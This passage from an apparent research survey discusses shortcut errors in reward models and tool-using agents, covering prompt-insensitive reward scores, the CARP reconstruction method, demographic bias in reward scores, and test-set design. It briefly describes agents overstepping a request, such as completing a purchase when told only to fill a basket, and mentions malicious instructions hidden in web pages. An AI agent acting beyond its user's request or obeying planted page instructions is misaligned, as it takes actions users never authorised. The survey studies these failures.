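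A constant gap also doesn't prove that a reward model ignores the prompt. Suppose two responses score 5 and 3 with their own prompt, and −4 and −6 with an unrelated one. The gap is 2 both times, but both scores fall by 9 with the unrelated prompt, so the model clearly detects the mismatch. It has a narrower fault, which is that it should have scored the two irrelevant responses nearly equally.

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) found that current reward models do use the prompt to judge overall quality. For each prompt, it compared the average score a model gave the responses with their average human rating. The correlation was between 0.40 and 0.58 with the real prompts, but between −0.03 and 0.15 when every prompt was replaced with the same instruction.

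Removing a component of the score can discard useful information, so the choice of remedy depends partly on what the reward model is used for. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted a separate average for each prompt, the ranking of responses to the same prompt stayed the same. But when they used the adjusted scores to select the best 30% of responses across all prompts, the selected responses were worse for all six of their main reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

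*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* instead splits the reward model's features into two groups, one for predicting the reward and one for irrelevant properties such as length. Like the visual methods that suppress a cue, this requires deciding what is irrelevant, and even length matters if the prompt asks for a short answer.

### Reconstructing the prompt from the response

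Lu and colleagues' own method, CARP, resembles instruction reconstruction for robots. It trains a decoder to use features of the response to predict a vector representing the prompt. Each of 20,000 training prompts has four responses, so that the decoder learns what the responses have in common rather than one writer's style.

The decoder's squared error, s, measures how poorly a response matches its prompt. With r for the reward and the subscripts c and r for the chosen and rejected responses, the reward model minimises

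−log σ(r_c − r_r + k(s_c − s_r))

where k sets the strength of the adjustment. If the chosen response matches the prompt better, s_c − s_r is negative, and the model has to separate the two rewards further to reach the same loss.

CARP raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 83.1% to 85.4%, while RRM reached 84.4% in the same experiment. In another test, the reward model chose between a lengthened response and a similar one that drifted off topic. The model was right 50.0% of the time after ordinary training, no better than guessing, and 64.2% of the time with CARP.

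It is less clear that reconstruction caused the improvement. The decoder's error was lower for the original response than for a longer or more flattering rewrite in 87.7% of cases, but the decoder identified the human-preferred response only 48.7% of the time. Lu and colleagues take this to mean that the decoder adds information missing from the human labels. The adjustment could also help simply by making the reward model fit those labels less closely. Shuffling the decoder's errors among the training examples would test this.

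A response can also make its prompt easy to reconstruct without doing what the prompt asks. For example, it could begin "You asked for a two-sentence summary" and continue for a page. As with robots, a second decoder given only the input, such as the passage to be summarised, would provide a baseline.

A safe refusal may look less relevant to the prompt than a harmful answer, so CARP turns off the adjustment when the chosen response matches the prompt much worse than the rejected one. Accuracy on safety questions still fell from 89.7% to 88.2%.

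### Agents that use tools and computers

An agent that operates a website or an app can also follow a familiar workflow when the user has asked for something else. For example, it might complete a purchase after the user told it only to fill the basket. Here the screen corresponds to the scene, and the usual next click to the familiar action.

*MultiVerse* (2026) tests whether tool-using agents follow instructions about how to behave, which annotators added to tasks that a reference model could solve. Averaged over the models, agents most often broke instructions about the content and format of their replies, when to ask for clarification, and which procedures to follow. But GPT-6 Astra broke only 1.1% of the clarification instructions, the lowest rate of any model. In the multi-turn tasks, the annotators kept adding instructions until the reference model failed, so failure rates on those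 tasks will be higher than in ordinary use.

These violations might have causes other than a shortcut. An agent might forget an instruction during a long task or find two instructions hard to combine. A crossed test would give the agent "put the book in the basket" and "buy the book" from the same starting screen and record the first action that should differ between them.

*When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) covers how to detect and correct actions that depart from the user's request. Some of these actions have causes other than a familiar workflow, such as malicious instructions hidden in a web page. There appears to be no published test of a training remedy for familiar-workflow errors in tool-using, web or computer-use agents, so it is unknown whether the gains in robotics or reward modelling would carry over to these agents.

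The most direct experiment would be to record several tasks from each starting screen, then compare training on these recordings with training on an equal number of ordinary ones. This is easier in software because a test environment can return to exactly the same state before each request.

### What changes when the scene is text

Some robot methods have no direct equivalent in text. An engineer can reflect the objects across a table and transform the robot's path to match, but a passage has no fixed geometry to reflect. The engineer can change a fact in the passage instead, though someone then has to work out the new answer.

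Checking a language model's answer can also be harder. A simulator can confirm that a bowl is in a drawer, and a program can check a number or a word limit. Judging whether a summary is faithful usually takes a person or another model, and that model may rely on shortcuts of its own. Replaying an agent's recorded clicks is unreliable if the website has since changed.

Many requests have several correct answers. A response written for "explain this simply" may also be a good answer to "explain this to a child", so using it as a negative example for the second request could train the model to avoid a good answer. Even a perfect decoder could not infer from the response which request produced it. Researchers should therefore accept any response that meets the request, and treat one as a negative only when they can name the requirement it breaks.

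Training a model to react more strongly to its instructions may make it oversensitive to wording. Farajidizaji and Raina tried three phrasings of each request, and on the financial news task the 9-billion-parameter model's failure rate had a standard deviation of 47 points across them. In *SynthDCB* (2026), which tests agents that control devices, OpenAI's Astra completed 36 percentage points fewer tasks with implicit instructions than with standard ones. The implicit instructions also left out details, so wording doesn't account for the whole drop.

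Reward models can be sensitive to details that should not affect their scores. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) tested one on identical responses to prompts that differed only in the race or gender mentioned. The model gave systematically higher scores when the prompt described someone as white or male.

Training and test sets therefore need prompts that should not change the answer, like hard positives for a matching model, as well as prompts that should. A small set for the problem about pens could look like this:

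| Change | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| "Work out the total number of pens" | 12 |
| Add that the boxes belong to Maria | 12 |
| "Give twice the answer" | 24 |
| Change 3 boxes to 5 | 20 |

A model that uses the scene shortcut fails the fourth row, and an oversensitive one fails the second or third. A model that has memorised an answer to the familiar question fails the last row.
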